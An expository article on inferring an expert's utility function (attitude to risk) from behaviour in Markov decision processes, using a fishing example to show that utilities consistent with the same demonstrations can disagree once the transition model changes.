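# Why utilities inferred from an expert's behaviour may fail to transfer when the transition model or the reward changes

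## What is inferred from an expert's behaviour, and why would it be expected to carry over?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour. An observer watches an expert, someone who is good at a task, and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available. A reward function gives a numerical score to each situation and action. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a self-driving car that must merge into a congested freeway. A programmer can use recordings of human drivers on the entry ramp to infer how a typical driver weighs safety against speed, instead of guessing those weights.

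In utility learning, the observer already knows the reward the expert gets for each action and wants to infer the expert's attitude to risk, meaning how much certain gain the expert would give up for a chance of a larger one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, posed this problem for sequential decisions and examined what the inferred utilities can be used for. Observers usually want to predict the expert, or act on the expert's behalf, in a setting where the expert has not yet acted. Inferred utilities are mostly unsuited to this, because many utility functions usually fit one expert's behaviour, and two that fit equally well can favour different actions once the environment changes.

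### States, actions and returns

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a horizon H, the number of decisions. Its transition model p gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and its reward function r gives the number the agent receives for each state and action. In Lazzati and Metelli's version, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and both p and r may vary with the stage.

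A fisher has two days to work, so H = 2. On the first morning she is in the harbour and can stay inshore or sail out. Inshore waters yield a catch worth 0.2 each day. If she sails out, she catches nothing on the first day, and by the next morning she is over a shoal with probability ½ and over empty water with probability ½. The second day's catch is worth 1 over the shoal and 0 over empty water.

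A policy is a rule that fixes the action to take at every point. The fisher has only one real decision, whether to stay inshore or sail out, so she has two policies. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, and a policy's return distribution lists the possible returns with their probabilities. Staying inshore gives a return of 0.4 for certain. Sailing out gives 0 or 1, each with probability ½, so its average return is 0.5. A change in the transition model (a rarer shoal, say) alters the return distribution of sailing out by moving probability between returns, and a change in the reward function (a lower price for fish) alters it by changing the returns themselves.

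### The task and the attitude to risk

The reward function describes the fisher's task. It ranks a return of 1 above 0.4 and 0.4 above nothing, but it does not determine whether an even chance of 1 is better than a certain 0.4. Most work on IRL assumes that the expert maximises the expected return. Such an expert is risk-neutral and takes the even chance by sailing out.

A utility function U is a more flexible way to close the gap. It assigns a value U(G) to each return G, and the agent maximises the expectation of that value. If U is linear, the agent is risk-neutral, as before. If U is concave, each further unit of return adds less value than the one before, so the agent is risk-averse and will accept a lower average return for more certainty. If U is convex, each further unit adds more, so the agent is risk-seeking. The table shows the results for the fisher, with a second column for richer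 inshore waters that yield 0.3 a day.

| Utility function | Inshore, return 0.4 | Inshore, return 0.6 | Sailing out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, U(G) = G | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Sails out at 0.4, stays in at 0.6 |
| Concave, U(G) = √(2G) | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.71 | Stays in both times |
| Convex, U(G) = G²/2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.25 | Sails out both times |

The attitude to risk needs a function of its own because, in general, adjusting the rewards cannot make a risk-neutral agent behave like a cautious one. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Expected utility theory represents this preference with a concave function of money. To reproduce it in a risk-neutral agent, a second reward function, again one that depends only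 on the current state and action, would need a return equal to that concave function of the first return. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns endless runs in which later rewards count for less, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a change of scale and a constant. The second return therefore cannot be a curved transformation of the first, such as the exponential, quadratic and isoelastic (power or logarithmic) utilities that economists commonly use.

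The theorem has an exception. If only some runs are possible, for instance because the environment branches like a tree and no state can be reached in two ways, one can build the curvature into the rewards. The fisher's problem is such a tree. Under the concave utility in the table, a catch of 1 over the shoal is worth 1.41 to a fisher with an empty hold, so one could write 1.41 into the reward function. But if she arrives over the same shoal in another season with 0.4 already in the hold, the same catch adds only √2.8 − √0.8, or about 0.78, and that reward function would be wrong. Skalse and Abate make the general point that a reward function built this way would no longer induce the same behaviour in a different environment.

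### An expert who maximises expected utility

Lazzati and Metelli keep the two functions apart. They assume that the expert has a reward function rᴱ and a utility function Uᴱ, and follows a policy πᴱ that maximises

E[ Uᴱ( r₁ᴱ(s₁,a₁) + … + r_Hᴱ(s_H,a_H) ) ],

where the expectation runs over everything that can happen under the policy and the transition model. The utility applies once, to the total, and not to each reward as it arrives. One can read the formula as ordinary expected utility theory, in the tradition of von Neumann and Morgenstern: each policy is a lottery ticket whose prizes are returns, and the expert picks the best ticket.

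The model restricts Uᴱ in a few ways. It must be continuous and strictly increasing, so that more return is always better. It must also satisfy U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. These last two conditions rule out no attitude to risk. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which lottery comes out best, and so one is free to pin down both ends of the curve. Only the shape in between carries information. (All three utilities in the table meet the conditions, with H = 2.)

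If the transition model is deterministic, an expert's behaviour doesn't reveal the shape of their utility function. Each sequence of actions leads to one return, and every strictly increasing utility function ranks the highest return first. An observer can learn about an expert's attitude to risk only from choices that involve uncertain returns.

Another consequence is that the expert's best action can depend on the past. In an ordinary MDP, a risk-neutral agent always has an optimal policy that is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the stage. Suppose instead that a person can arrive in the same state with either 1000 euros or nothing, and then chooses between a safe action that brings 50 euros and a risky one that sometimes brings 150 euros and sometimes nothing. Lazzati and Metelli, who give this example, expect most people to gamble if they already have 1000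 euros and to take the safe 50 if they have nothing.

A single fixed utility function can produce both choices. Suppose the gamble succeeds half the time and utility is proportional to the square root of the total. For someone with nothing, the safe action has an expected utility of √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble ½√150 ≈ 6.12. For someone with 1000 euros, the safe action has √1050 ≈ 32.40 and the gamble ½(√1150 + √1000) ≈ 32.77. The square root is steep near zero and almost straight around 1000, so risk aversion falls as the total grows. An exponential utility, such as one proportional to 1 − e^(−cG), is also curved but doesn't have this effect, because the amount already earned only multiplies the difference in expected utility between the options by a positive factor, which doesn't change which option is preferred.

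To act optimally, experts need to know only the state, the stage and the reward earned so far, not how they earned it. A planner can therefore add the running total to the state, set the reward to zero until the last stage, and then give the utility of the final total as the reward. This turns the problem into a larger but ordinary MDP. An observer who ignores the running total can be badly wrong. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-stage environment in which the best Markovian policy falls 0.5 short of the best policy overall, on a utility scale from 0 to 4.

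Lazzati and Metelli tested whether people take their earnings so far into account when making decisions. They asked 15 members of their laboratory to consider an MDP with five decisions, rewards in euros and four levels, with higher levels paying more. At each level, a participant could stay put for a standard payment (30 euros at the starting level, 500 at the top), try to climb for no payment with a one-in-three chance of success, or take double the standard payment with a one-in-five risk of falling a level. Participants knew all the probabilities and payments, and said what they would do in 33 situations that differed in level, stage and money earned so far. Nine of these situations were at the starting level at the fourth decision and differed only in the money earned, which ranged from 0 to 400 euros.

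Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the amount already earned. This is decent evidence against models that allow only Markovian policies, since the behaviour appeared even in a tiny environment. It is weaker evidence for the specific model Lazzati and Metelli propose. The participants were colleagues describing choices about imaginary money, and people can consider their earnings for reasons unrelated to a fixed utility of the final total, such as wanting not to fall below some target.

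To test the shape of the utility more directly, Lazzati and Metelli used the same answers to compute the share of the attainable expected utility that each participant's plan would lose if a given utility function were the participant's true one. The average loss was 28% with a linear (risk-neutral) utility and 13% with a square-root (risk-averse) utility. Risk aversion therefore explains the plans better than risk neutrality does, but not fully.

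### What the observer knows and what is missing

The model has a reward function and a utility function, and an observer may not know one or both of them. Inferring the utility function when the reward function is known is called utility learning. Inferring the reward function when the utility function is known is IRL, and nearly all work on IRL assumes that the utility is linear. An observer who knows neither function has to infer both from the same behaviour.

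Lazzati and Metelli regard the last problem as the most interesting and the hardest, because it assumes least. They nevertheless concentrate on utility learning, partly as a step towards the harder problem and partly because it is useful in itself. When the observer can see the payments, as with the 15 participants, only the attitude to risk remains to be inferred. Utility learning is also the most favourable case for the observer. If behaviour does not determine the utility when the reward function is known, it will not do so when the reward function is unknown.

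### The case for transfer

The argument that inferred preferences should carry over is older than utility learning and was first made about reward functions. Arora and Doshi trace it to Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 1998. If an observer copies the expert's policy, even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make the copy useless, and there is no straightforward way to repair it. The same change does not alter the reward function. Andrew Ng and Russell later called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

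For example, an observer sees a risk-neutral fisher sail out to open water and copies the action. The next season, the chance of finding the shoal drops from one half to one fifth. An observer who follows the copied policy still sails out, for an expected return of 0.2. An observer who knows the value of each catch can recalculate and stay inshore, for a return of 0.4.

The possibility that a learned reward function will transfer to new settings is still the standard motivation for inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) asks whether a reward function learned from one car in one city could be used to train another car in another city. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a cloned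 policy, which is tied to the transition model it came from, with a reward function, which "can, in principle, transfer".

Lazzati and Metelli extend this expectation to risk, presenting the utility function as a succinct and transferable representation of the expert's attitude towards it. A utility function seems even easier to transfer than a reward function. A reward function is defined for particular states and actions, so it gives no value for a state that did not exist before. Because a utility function takes only the return, a single number, it can be applied to any task with the same range of returns. It should therefore still apply when the transition model or the reward function changes. On this view, someone who is cautious about fishing income should be equally cautious about the same sums from farming.

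The laboratory survey gives some reason to doubt that people are really so consistent. Lazzati and Metelli also asked the 15 participants what chance of winning 5000 euros, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as a certain 10 euros, a certain 30, and so on up to 2000. Each participant's answers to these one-off questions trace out a personal utility curve. The personal curves described the participants' five-stage plans less well than the single square-root curve did for everyone, with an average shortfall of 22% against 13%. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply their one-off attitudes to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this one small environment. The theory nevertheless assumes that the expert has one fixed utility function.

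Even if that is granted, the argument shows only that the expert's *true* function carries over. An observer has an *inferred* function, and knows only that it makes the expert's behaviour optimal in the environment where the expert acted. Whether that is enough for the inferred function to carry over depends on what transfer requires.

The source is the environment in which the observer watched the expert, and the target is the changed environment, with transition model p′ and reward function r′. An inferred utility function Û transfers to the target if every policy that is optimal there under Û is also optimal there under Uᴱ. Lazzati and Metelli use a slightly stricter standard for predicting the expert, which requires Û and Uᴱ to have exactly the same optimal policies in the target. The two standards differ when the expert is indifferent between two optimal policies and Û favours one of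 them. Someone who acts on Û then loses nothing, but someone who uses it to forecast the expert will miss a policy the expert might follow. If the two functions have no optimal policy in common, Û fails by either standard.

For reward functions the definition is the same, with r̂ and rᴱ in place of Û and Uᴱ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a tolerance, calling r̂ ε-transferable to a set of transition models if, under each of them, the optimal policy for r̂ achieves a value under rᴱ within ε of the maximum. The agents they study also get a bonus for randomness, so there is exactly one optimal policy for r̂ under each transition model. Villin and colleagues likewise judge a learned reward function by its largest shortfall over the available transition models.

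That shortfall is the regret: the expected utility lost, by the expert's true function, by following a given policy instead of the best one. For a policy π in the target it equals

J*(Uᴱ; p′, r′) − J^π(Uᴱ; p′, r′),

where J^π is the expected utility of π and J* is the highest expected utility that any policy achieves. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the corresponding difference in expected return as the loss from planning with an uncertain reward function under a new transition model. An inferred function transfers exactly when all its optimal policies have zero regret, and when it does not transfer, the regret measures the damage. If the cautious fisher in the table, with 0.2 a day to be had inshore, let a risk-neutral adviser send her out to sea, her regret would be 0.89 − 0.71, or about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to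 2.

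## Why do many utilities fit the same expert?

An observer who knows the environment and the expert's policy can test any candidate utility function. The candidate passes if an agent with that utility could do no better than follow the expert's policy. Lazzati and Metelli call the set of all utilities that pass the feasible set. Written out, it is

{ U : J^πᴱ(U; p, r) = J*(U; p, r) },

where U ranges over the utility functions that the model allows, strictly increasing and with both ends fixed. The idea follows one in IRL, where many reward functions can likewise explain the same behaviour, as Lazzati and Metelli note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). The expert's true utility Uᴱ always belongs to the feasible set, because the model assumes that the expert acts optimally. It is rarely the only member.

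### One inequality for each rejected policy

With finitely many states, actions and stages, only finitely many returns are possible. Write η^π(G) for the probability that policy π produces the return G. The expected utility of π is the sum of η^π(G)·U(G) over the possible returns. However curved U may be, this sum is linear in the values U(G), because the probabilities depend only on the environment and the policy. So for every policy π that the expert could have followed instead, a fitting utility has to satisfy

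Σ U(G)·[ηᴱ(G) − η^π(G)] ≥ 0,

where ηᴱ is the return distribution of the expert's policy.

Suppose the fisher stays inshore for a certain return of 0.4 when she could have sailed out for a 50% chance of a return of 1 and otherwise nothing. She has only one alternative, so with U(0) = 0 the observer gets one inequality, U(0.4) ≥ ½U(1). The linear utility violates it, since 0.4 is less than 0.5, and the square-root utility satisfies it. Every other increasing utility whose value at 0.4 is at least half its value at 1 also satisfies it, whatever its shape elsewhere.

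If two different utilities satisfy all the inequalities, then infinitely many do, because any weighted average of the two also satisfies them and is still strictly increasing with the same endpoints.

There is also a general reason to expect more than one utility to fit the same expert. Lazzati and Metelli prove that replacing one utility with another changes the expected utility of any policy by no more than the largest gap between the two utilities over the possible returns. Suppose that, under the expert's own utility Uᴱ, the expert's policy beats every policy with a different return distribution by at least some margin m. Then the expert's policy is also optimal under any utility that stays within m/2 of Uᴱ at each possible return. The observer could hope to determine the values of Uᴱ only if the expert were exactly indifferent between policies with different return distributions.

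### A worked example

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the feasible set with a two-stage environment in which only the first action matters. Action a₁ leads to a return of 2 with probability 0.1, 1.5 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4. Action a₂ leads to 1.5 with probability 0.8 and to 1 with probability 0.2. The expert chooses a₁, so a fitting utility must satisfy

0.1·U(2) + 0.5·U(1.5) + 0.4·U(1) ≥ 0.8·U(1.5) + 0.2·U(1).

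Since H = 2, U(2) equals 2. Collecting terms gives 0.2 + 0.2·U(1) ≥ 0.3·U(1.5), or

U(1.5) ≤ ⅔ + ⅔·U(1).

The table shows whether four utilities meet this condition. The last two are linear between the values shown, with U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2. One rises mostly below a return of 1, and the other mostly above 1.5.

| Utility function | U(1) | U(1.5) | Upper limit for U(1.5) | Expected utility of a₁ | Expected utility of a₂ | Fits? |
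|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, U(G) = G | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.40 | No |
| Convex, U(G) = G²/2 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| Early climb | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.51 | 1.48 | Yes |
| Late climb | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.36 | Yes |

The risk-neutral utility cannot explain the expert's choice of a₁, because a₂ has the higher average return. The convex utility under which the fisher went out to sea cannot explain it either, so a moderate taste for risk is not enough.

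The two utilities that fit imply very different attitudes to risk. Given a choice between a certain return of 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0, an agent whose utility climbs early takes the certain 1, which has a utility of 1.4, over the gamble, which has an expected utility of 1.0. An agent whose utility climbs late takes the gamble, because the certain 1 has a utility of only 0.2. Lazzati and Metelli's two counterexamples to transfer use pairs of fitting utilities that differ in this way.

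The expert's choice of a₁ still narrows the possible utilities. Before seeing it, the observer could only assume that 0 < U(1) < U(1.5) < 2. The pairs of values that satisfy this fill a triangle on a graph with U(1) on one axis and U(1.5) on the other, and the choice of a₁ rules out two thirds of its area. But it restricts the two values only jointly, so each on its own can still lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The observer also learns nothing about the utility of returns that cannot occur in this environment. For example, U(0.5) can take any value between 0 and U(1), which matters if a new reward function makes a return of 0.5 possible.

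### Increments

It is easier to see what a choice reveals if one looks at how much the utility rises from each return to the next. List the possible returns in order, together with 0 and H, as G₀ < G₁ < … < Gₙ. The increments of U are the differences

Δᵢ = U(Gᵢ) − U(Gᵢ₋₁).

They are all positive and add up to H. A run that ends with a return of at least Gᵢ collects the increment Δᵢ, and any other run misses it. The expected utility of a policy is therefore the sum of the increments, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it, and the inequality for a rejected policy π becomes

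Σ Δᵢ·[Pᴱ(G ≥ Gᵢ) − P^π(G ≥ Gᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where Pᴱ and P^π are the probabilities under the expert's policy and under π.

In the example, Δ₁ is the rise from 0 to 1, Δ₂ the rise from 1 to 1.5, and Δ₃ the rise from 1.5 to 2. Both actions always reach 1, so Δ₁ drops out. The expert's action reaches 1.5 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, and reaches 2 with probability 0.1 instead of 0. The condition is 0.1·Δ₃ − 0.2·Δ₂ ≥ 0, or

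Δ₃ ≥ 2Δ₂.

By choosing a₁, the expert gives up a 0.2 chance of the middle increment for a 0.1 chance of the top one, so the top increment must be worth at least twice as much. The two are equal for the linear utility, and the top one is only 1.4 times as large for G²/2, so neither fits. No concave utility can fit, because its increments over equal distances never grow. The observer can therefore rule out that the expert is risk-averse over the whole range. But the choice leaves open the size of Δ₁, which largely determines whether the expert would prefer a certain 1 or an even chance of 2.

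If the expert's policy is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of return, all the coefficients are zero or positive. Every increasing utility then satisfies the inequality, so we cannot infer the expert's attitude to risk from this choice.

Researchers used linear constraints of this kind long before anyone applied them to utilities in MDPs. In 2001, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit derived them from observed play in decision trees, a simpler model without intermediate rewards. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes how they then put a prior probability distribution over the possible utilities, updated it on the observed actions and drew a utility from the result. The prior lets the observer arrive at a single utility, but when the behaviour does not distinguish between two utilities, only the prior can make one more probable than the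 other.

Economists use similar inequalities to find out whether any utility fits. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tests whether people's choices are consistent with expected utility by checking whether a finite system of linear inequalities in the utility values has a solution, that is, whether the feasible set is non-empty. If it is, transfer depends on how large the set is.

*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also describes a utility by its increments, but learns about them by asking questions. In each round a person chooses between a certain amount and a lottery with two outcomes. The answer adds one linear inequality, which cuts away part of the region of increments still possible, and the method picks the next question so that its cut passes near the middle of what is left. Someone who only watches an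 expert cannot choose the cuts, and in the two-stage example the environment produces only one, however long they watch.

### Several stages

The number of policies to compare grows quickly as problems get longer. Lazzati and Metelli give an equivalent condition that checks one decision at a time. At every combination of state, stage and accumulated reward that the expert reaches with positive probability, the expert's action must be at least as good as every other action, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on under the utility being tested. Each comparison with another action stands for several linear inequalities, one for each way of continuing after that action.

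The accumulated reward is part of the condition because the same state can yield different information at different totals. Recall the person who gambles on an even chance of 150 euros when starting with 1000, but takes the safe 50 when starting with nothing. If luck determines the starting amount, the observer gets two inequalities:

U(1150) − U(1050) ≥ U(1050) − U(1000) and U(50) − U(0) ≥ U(150) − U(50).

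One limits the shape of the utility around 1000 euros and the other limits it near zero.

Now suppose that the person's first action determines the starting amount, and that the person always takes the action that brings 1000 euros. The person then never arrives with nothing, so we lose the second inequality. The first action doesn't narrow down the utility either, because under every increasing utility, at least 1000 euros is better than at most 150. Asking what the person's policy prescribes for arriving with nothing wouldn't help, because what a policy prescribes for a situation that never arises doesn't affect expected utility, so an optimal policy can prescribe anything there.

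The better experts are at avoiding certain situations, the less their behaviour reveals about what they would do in them. A change in the environment may cause those situations to occur.

### Too little data and partial identifiability

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows the transition model, the rewards and the expert's whole policy. The feasible set contains every utility consistent with that information, so observing the same policy again doesn't shrink it. In the two-stage example, watching the expert choose a₁ a thousand times gives the same condition, Δ₃ ≥ 2Δ₂, as watching it once.

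Real observers also have to estimate from a limited number of runs, which is a separate problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 imagined a researcher who knows the exact probability distribution of the observations. Whatever this researcher still cannot determine is a problem of identification, which no sample size would solve. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one. Manski's simplest example is a survey that some people do not answer, where asking more people brings in more missing answers as well as more answers.

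Both problems can occur in the two-stage example. Suppose the observer estimates the return distribution of a₁ from a sample, and puts the chance of a return of 2 at 0.12 instead of 0.1, and of 1.5 at 0.48 instead of 0.5. The condition then becomes Δ₃ ≥ 1.67Δ₂, which wrongly admits some utilities, such as G³/4. More runs will move the 1.67 towards 2 and correct this mistake, but they won't distinguish the early climb from the late one, because both satisfy the correct condition.

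With finite data, an observer may have to accept a larger set of utilities than the feasible set, because estimation errors can make the expert's policy look slightly worse than optimal under the true utility. Lazzati and Metelli therefore accept every utility under which the policy is within a chosen tolerance of optimal. Under the risk-neutral utility, a₁ is worse than a₂ by only 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.05 would readmit that utility. More data justify a smaller tolerance, but in Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee for testing a single utility, halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many observed runs. Even a tolerance of zero would leave every utility in the feasible set.

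Manski writes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) that "gathering more of the same kind of data" cannot solve an identification problem. Solving one requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

A natural assumption is that the expert has a power utility, U(G) = 2(G/2)ᵏ. This family includes the linear, square-root and quadratic utilities from the fishing example, and its members differ only in k. The choice of a₁ then implies that k is at least about 3.1, which is a much sharper conclusion than Δ₃ ≥ 2Δ₂ but still leaves infinitely many values of k. The assumption also excludes the early climb only because it is not a power utility, even though it agrees with everything the expert did. Manski argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, and sees no good reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely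 to be true. Here, the expert's behaviour rules out the linear utility, which is the simplest of all.

Assumptions about the shape of the utility therefore need support from outside the demonstrations. To get it, the observer would have to see the expert choose between other return distributions, which requires another environment.

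## How can a change in the transition model make two fitting utilities disagree?

A change in the transition model can present the expert with a choice that the source never offered. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities from the same feasible set can then favour entirely different policies. They give two MDPs with the same states, actions, horizon, starting state and reward function r, but with different transition models p and p′. In the first MDP, the source, an expert follows a policy that is optimal under both of two utilities, U₁ and U₂. In the second, the target,

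Π*(U₁; p′, r) ∩ Π*(U₂; p′, r) = ∅,

where Π*(U; p′, r) is the set of all policies that are optimal in the target under the utility U. The two sets have no policy in common.

Both utilities explain everything the expert did, so either could be the expert's true one. An observer who settles on the wrong one will choose badly for the expert in the target and wrongly predict what the expert would do there.

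The result is an existence claim, so one example is enough to prove it. It does not show which changes are harmless or how many of the fitting utilities fail to transfer.

### The source environment

The example has two stages and five states. The agent starts in one state, takes a first action that gives no reward, and moves to one of the other four. Those four states give rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, whatever the agent does there, so only the first action matters.

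The fisher chooses between two routes on the first day and fishes on the second. Route a₁ leads to one of four fishing grounds, each with probability ¼, where the catches are worth 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Route a₂ leads only to the grounds worth 0.25 and 0.75, each with probability ½. She chooses a₁. The table also shows what changes in the target.

| | Return 0 | Return 0.25 | Return 0.75 | Return 1 | Average return |
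|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, source and target | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0.5 |
| a₂, source | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0.5 |
| a₂, target | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

She has rejected one alternative, so the observer gets one inequality:

¼U(0) + ¼U(0.25) + ¼U(0.75) + ¼U(1) ≥ ½U(0.25) + ½U(0.75).

Since U(0) = 0, multiplying by four and collecting terms leaves

U(1) ≥ U(0.25) + U(0.75).

The two routes have the same average return in the source. Moving a quarter of the probability from a return of 0.25 to 0, and another quarter from 0.75 to 1, turns a₂'s return distribution into a₁'s. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz, in *Increasing Risk*, construct it by adding to a probability distribution a step function that shifts weight towards the tails without changing the total probability or the mean.

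A fisher who was risk-averse over the whole range from 0 to 1 would have rejected the spread, so the observer can rule that out. But the extra risk did not lower her average return, so her choice doesn't show how much average return she would give up for a better chance of a full catch. She will have to make that trade-off in the target.

The risk-neutral utility also fits. It meets the condition with equality, since 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so a risk-neutral fisher would be indifferent between the routes. The fisher's behaviour would therefore not contradict an observer's assumption that she is risk-neutral.

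### Two utilities that fit

Lazzati and Metelli choose these values:

| Utility function | U(0) | U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| U₂ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Each utility can follow any continuous, strictly increasing curve between these points, and from 1 up to the endpoint U(2) = 2, because no other return is possible in either environment.

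U₁ and U₂ differ only in the value of a return of 0.75. Under U₁ it is worth almost nothing, as it might be for a fisher with a debt that only a full catch can pay off. Under U₂ it is worth about half as much as a return of 1.

Both utilities meet the condition, since 1.99 exceeds both 0.03 and 1. Under U₁, the expected utility in the source is 2.02/4 = 0.505 for route a₁ and 0.015 for a₂. Under U₂, it is 2.99/4 = 0.7475 for a₁ and 0.5 for a₂. Route a₁ is clearly better in both cases, so more data from the source would not rule out either utility.

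### The target environment

Now the fish move, so route a₂ leads to empty water with probability 0.7 and to the best ground with probability 0.3, instead of to the middling grounds. Route a₁ and the value of every catch stay the same.

The expected utility of a₂ is now 0.3 × 1.99 = 0.597 under both U₁ and U₂, because both assign the same value to a full catch. The expected utility of a₁ has not changed, and it differs between U₁ and U₂.

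| Utility function | a₁ in the target | a₂ in the target | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.505 | 0.597 | a₂ |
| U₂ | 0.7475 | 0.597 | a₁ |
| Risk-neutral, U(G) = G | 0.5 | 0.3 | a₁ |

All optimal policies therefore start with a₂ under U₁ and with a₁ under U₂, which proves the result.

Under U₁, a route's value depends almost entirely on its chance of a full catch. In the source, that chance was 25% for a₁ and zero for a₂. In the target, it is 30% for a₂, which makes a₂ the better route even though its average return has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3. Under U₂, a₁ is better, because the extra five percentage points do not make up for losing the chance of a return of 0.75.

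The change affects only the route that the fisher did not take. If she took a₁ again in the target, she would face the same four grounds with the same probabilities as before. An observer who tracked only what happens on her usual route would see no reason to revise anything, yet the best choice may have changed because the other route has.

If U₁ is the fisher's true utility and the observer plans with U₂, she loses 0.597 − 0.505 = 0.092. If U₂ is the true one and the observer plans with U₁, she loses 0.7475 − 0.597 = 0.1505, about a fifth of the most she could have had. In the second case, copying her old policy would have been better than planning with the inferred utility, because a₁ is still the best route under U₂. This runs contrary to the usual argument for inferring preferences.

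### The ratio behind the disagreement

A single number explains why the two utilities part ways. Let

x = (U(0.25) + U(0.75)) / U(1).

It measures how much the two middling returns are worth together, compared with a full catch. Because U is increasing, x must lie between 0 and 2. If one divides all expected utilities by U(1), which does not change their order, the choices look like this:

| | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | a₁ is optimal if |
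|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1 + x)/4 | x/2 | x ≤ 1 |
| Target | (1 + x)/4 | 0.3 | x ≥ 0.2 |

The fisher's choice in the source implies that x is at most 1, but it puts no lower limit on x. The choice in the target depends on whether x is above 0.2. For U₁, x is about 0.015, for U₂ it is about 0.50, and for the risk-neutral utility it is exactly 1. All three utilities therefore fit her behaviour in the source, but U₁ leads to a different choice in the target from the other two.

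The increments of the utility show where the missing information lies. Let Δ₁ be the rise from 0 to 0.25, Δ₂ the rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and Δ₃ the rise from 0.75 to 1. In the source, x ≤ 1 is the same condition as

Δ₃ ≥ Δ₁.

The middle increment drops out because both routes reach a return of at least 0.75 with probability ½. In the target, a₁ is optimal if

Δ₃ ≤ 9Δ₁ + 4Δ₂.

The observer knows that the top increment is at least as large as the bottom one, but now needs to know whether it exceeds a limit that depends heavily on the middle increment, Δ₂. Under U₁, Δ₂ is 0.01, so the limit is 0.13, far below the top increment of 1.97. Under U₂, Δ₂ is 0.98, so the limit is 4.01, well above the top increment of 1.00.

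The disagreement depends on the new transition model. If a₂ leads to the best ground with probability q, instead of 0.3, and otherwise to empty water, then by the same calculation a₁ is optimal if x ≥ 4q − 1.

- If q is at most 0.25, every increasing utility favours a₁, because a₁ is at least as likely as a₂ to reach any given level of return.
- If q is above 0.5, every fitting utility favours a₂, because x cannot exceed 1.
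- If q lies strictly between 0.25 and 0.5, some fitting utilities favour a₁ and others favour a₂.

So some changes to a₂ are harmless, including the drastic one in which it always leads to the best ground. A change is harmful here when it moves the threshold to a value of x that is still consistent with the fisher's behaviour.

### Milder utilities and smaller changes

U₁ may seem strange because it is nearly flat up to 0.75, rises steeply between 0.75 and 1, and is nearly flat again above 1. Among power utilities, U(G) = 2(G/2)ᵏ, x falls below 0.2 only if k is above about 5.6, which is an extreme taste for risk. If real experts never have such preferences, the example might seem to have little practical relevance.

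But the strange shape is needed only because Lazzati and Metelli set q to 0.3, which puts the threshold at 0.2. If q is 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.6, and utilities with much more ordinary shapes disagree. The risk-neutral utility has x = 1 and favours a₁ by 0.5 to 0.4. The cubic utility G³/4 has x ≈ 0.44 and favours a₂ by 0.100 to 0.090. Both fit the fisher's behaviour in the source.

The change in the environment need not be large either. Suppose that a₂ still leads to the two middling grounds, but now reaches the better of them with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. Under the risk-neutral utility, the two actions were tied in the source, but a₂ is now better, by 0.505 to 0.5. Under U₂, a₁ is still better, by 0.7475 to about 0.51. The two utilities therefore have no common optimal policy after a shift of one percentage point.

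The loss from such a shift can be large. If the fisher's true utility is U₂ and a risk-neutral adviser sends her along a₂, she loses about 0.24, more than in Lazzati and Metelli's example. If she is risk-neutral and the adviser uses U₂, she loses only 0.005. An observer cannot conclude that the expert has little at stake just because the change is small or because an inferred utility predicts only a small gain.

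### New returns are not the cause

Transfer can fail even when every return possible in the target was also possible in the source. The observer learns nothing about the utility of returns that cannot occur in the source, but the example above involves no such returns. The fisher's possible returns are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 in both environments, and the two utilities disagree in the target because the probabilities of those returns change.

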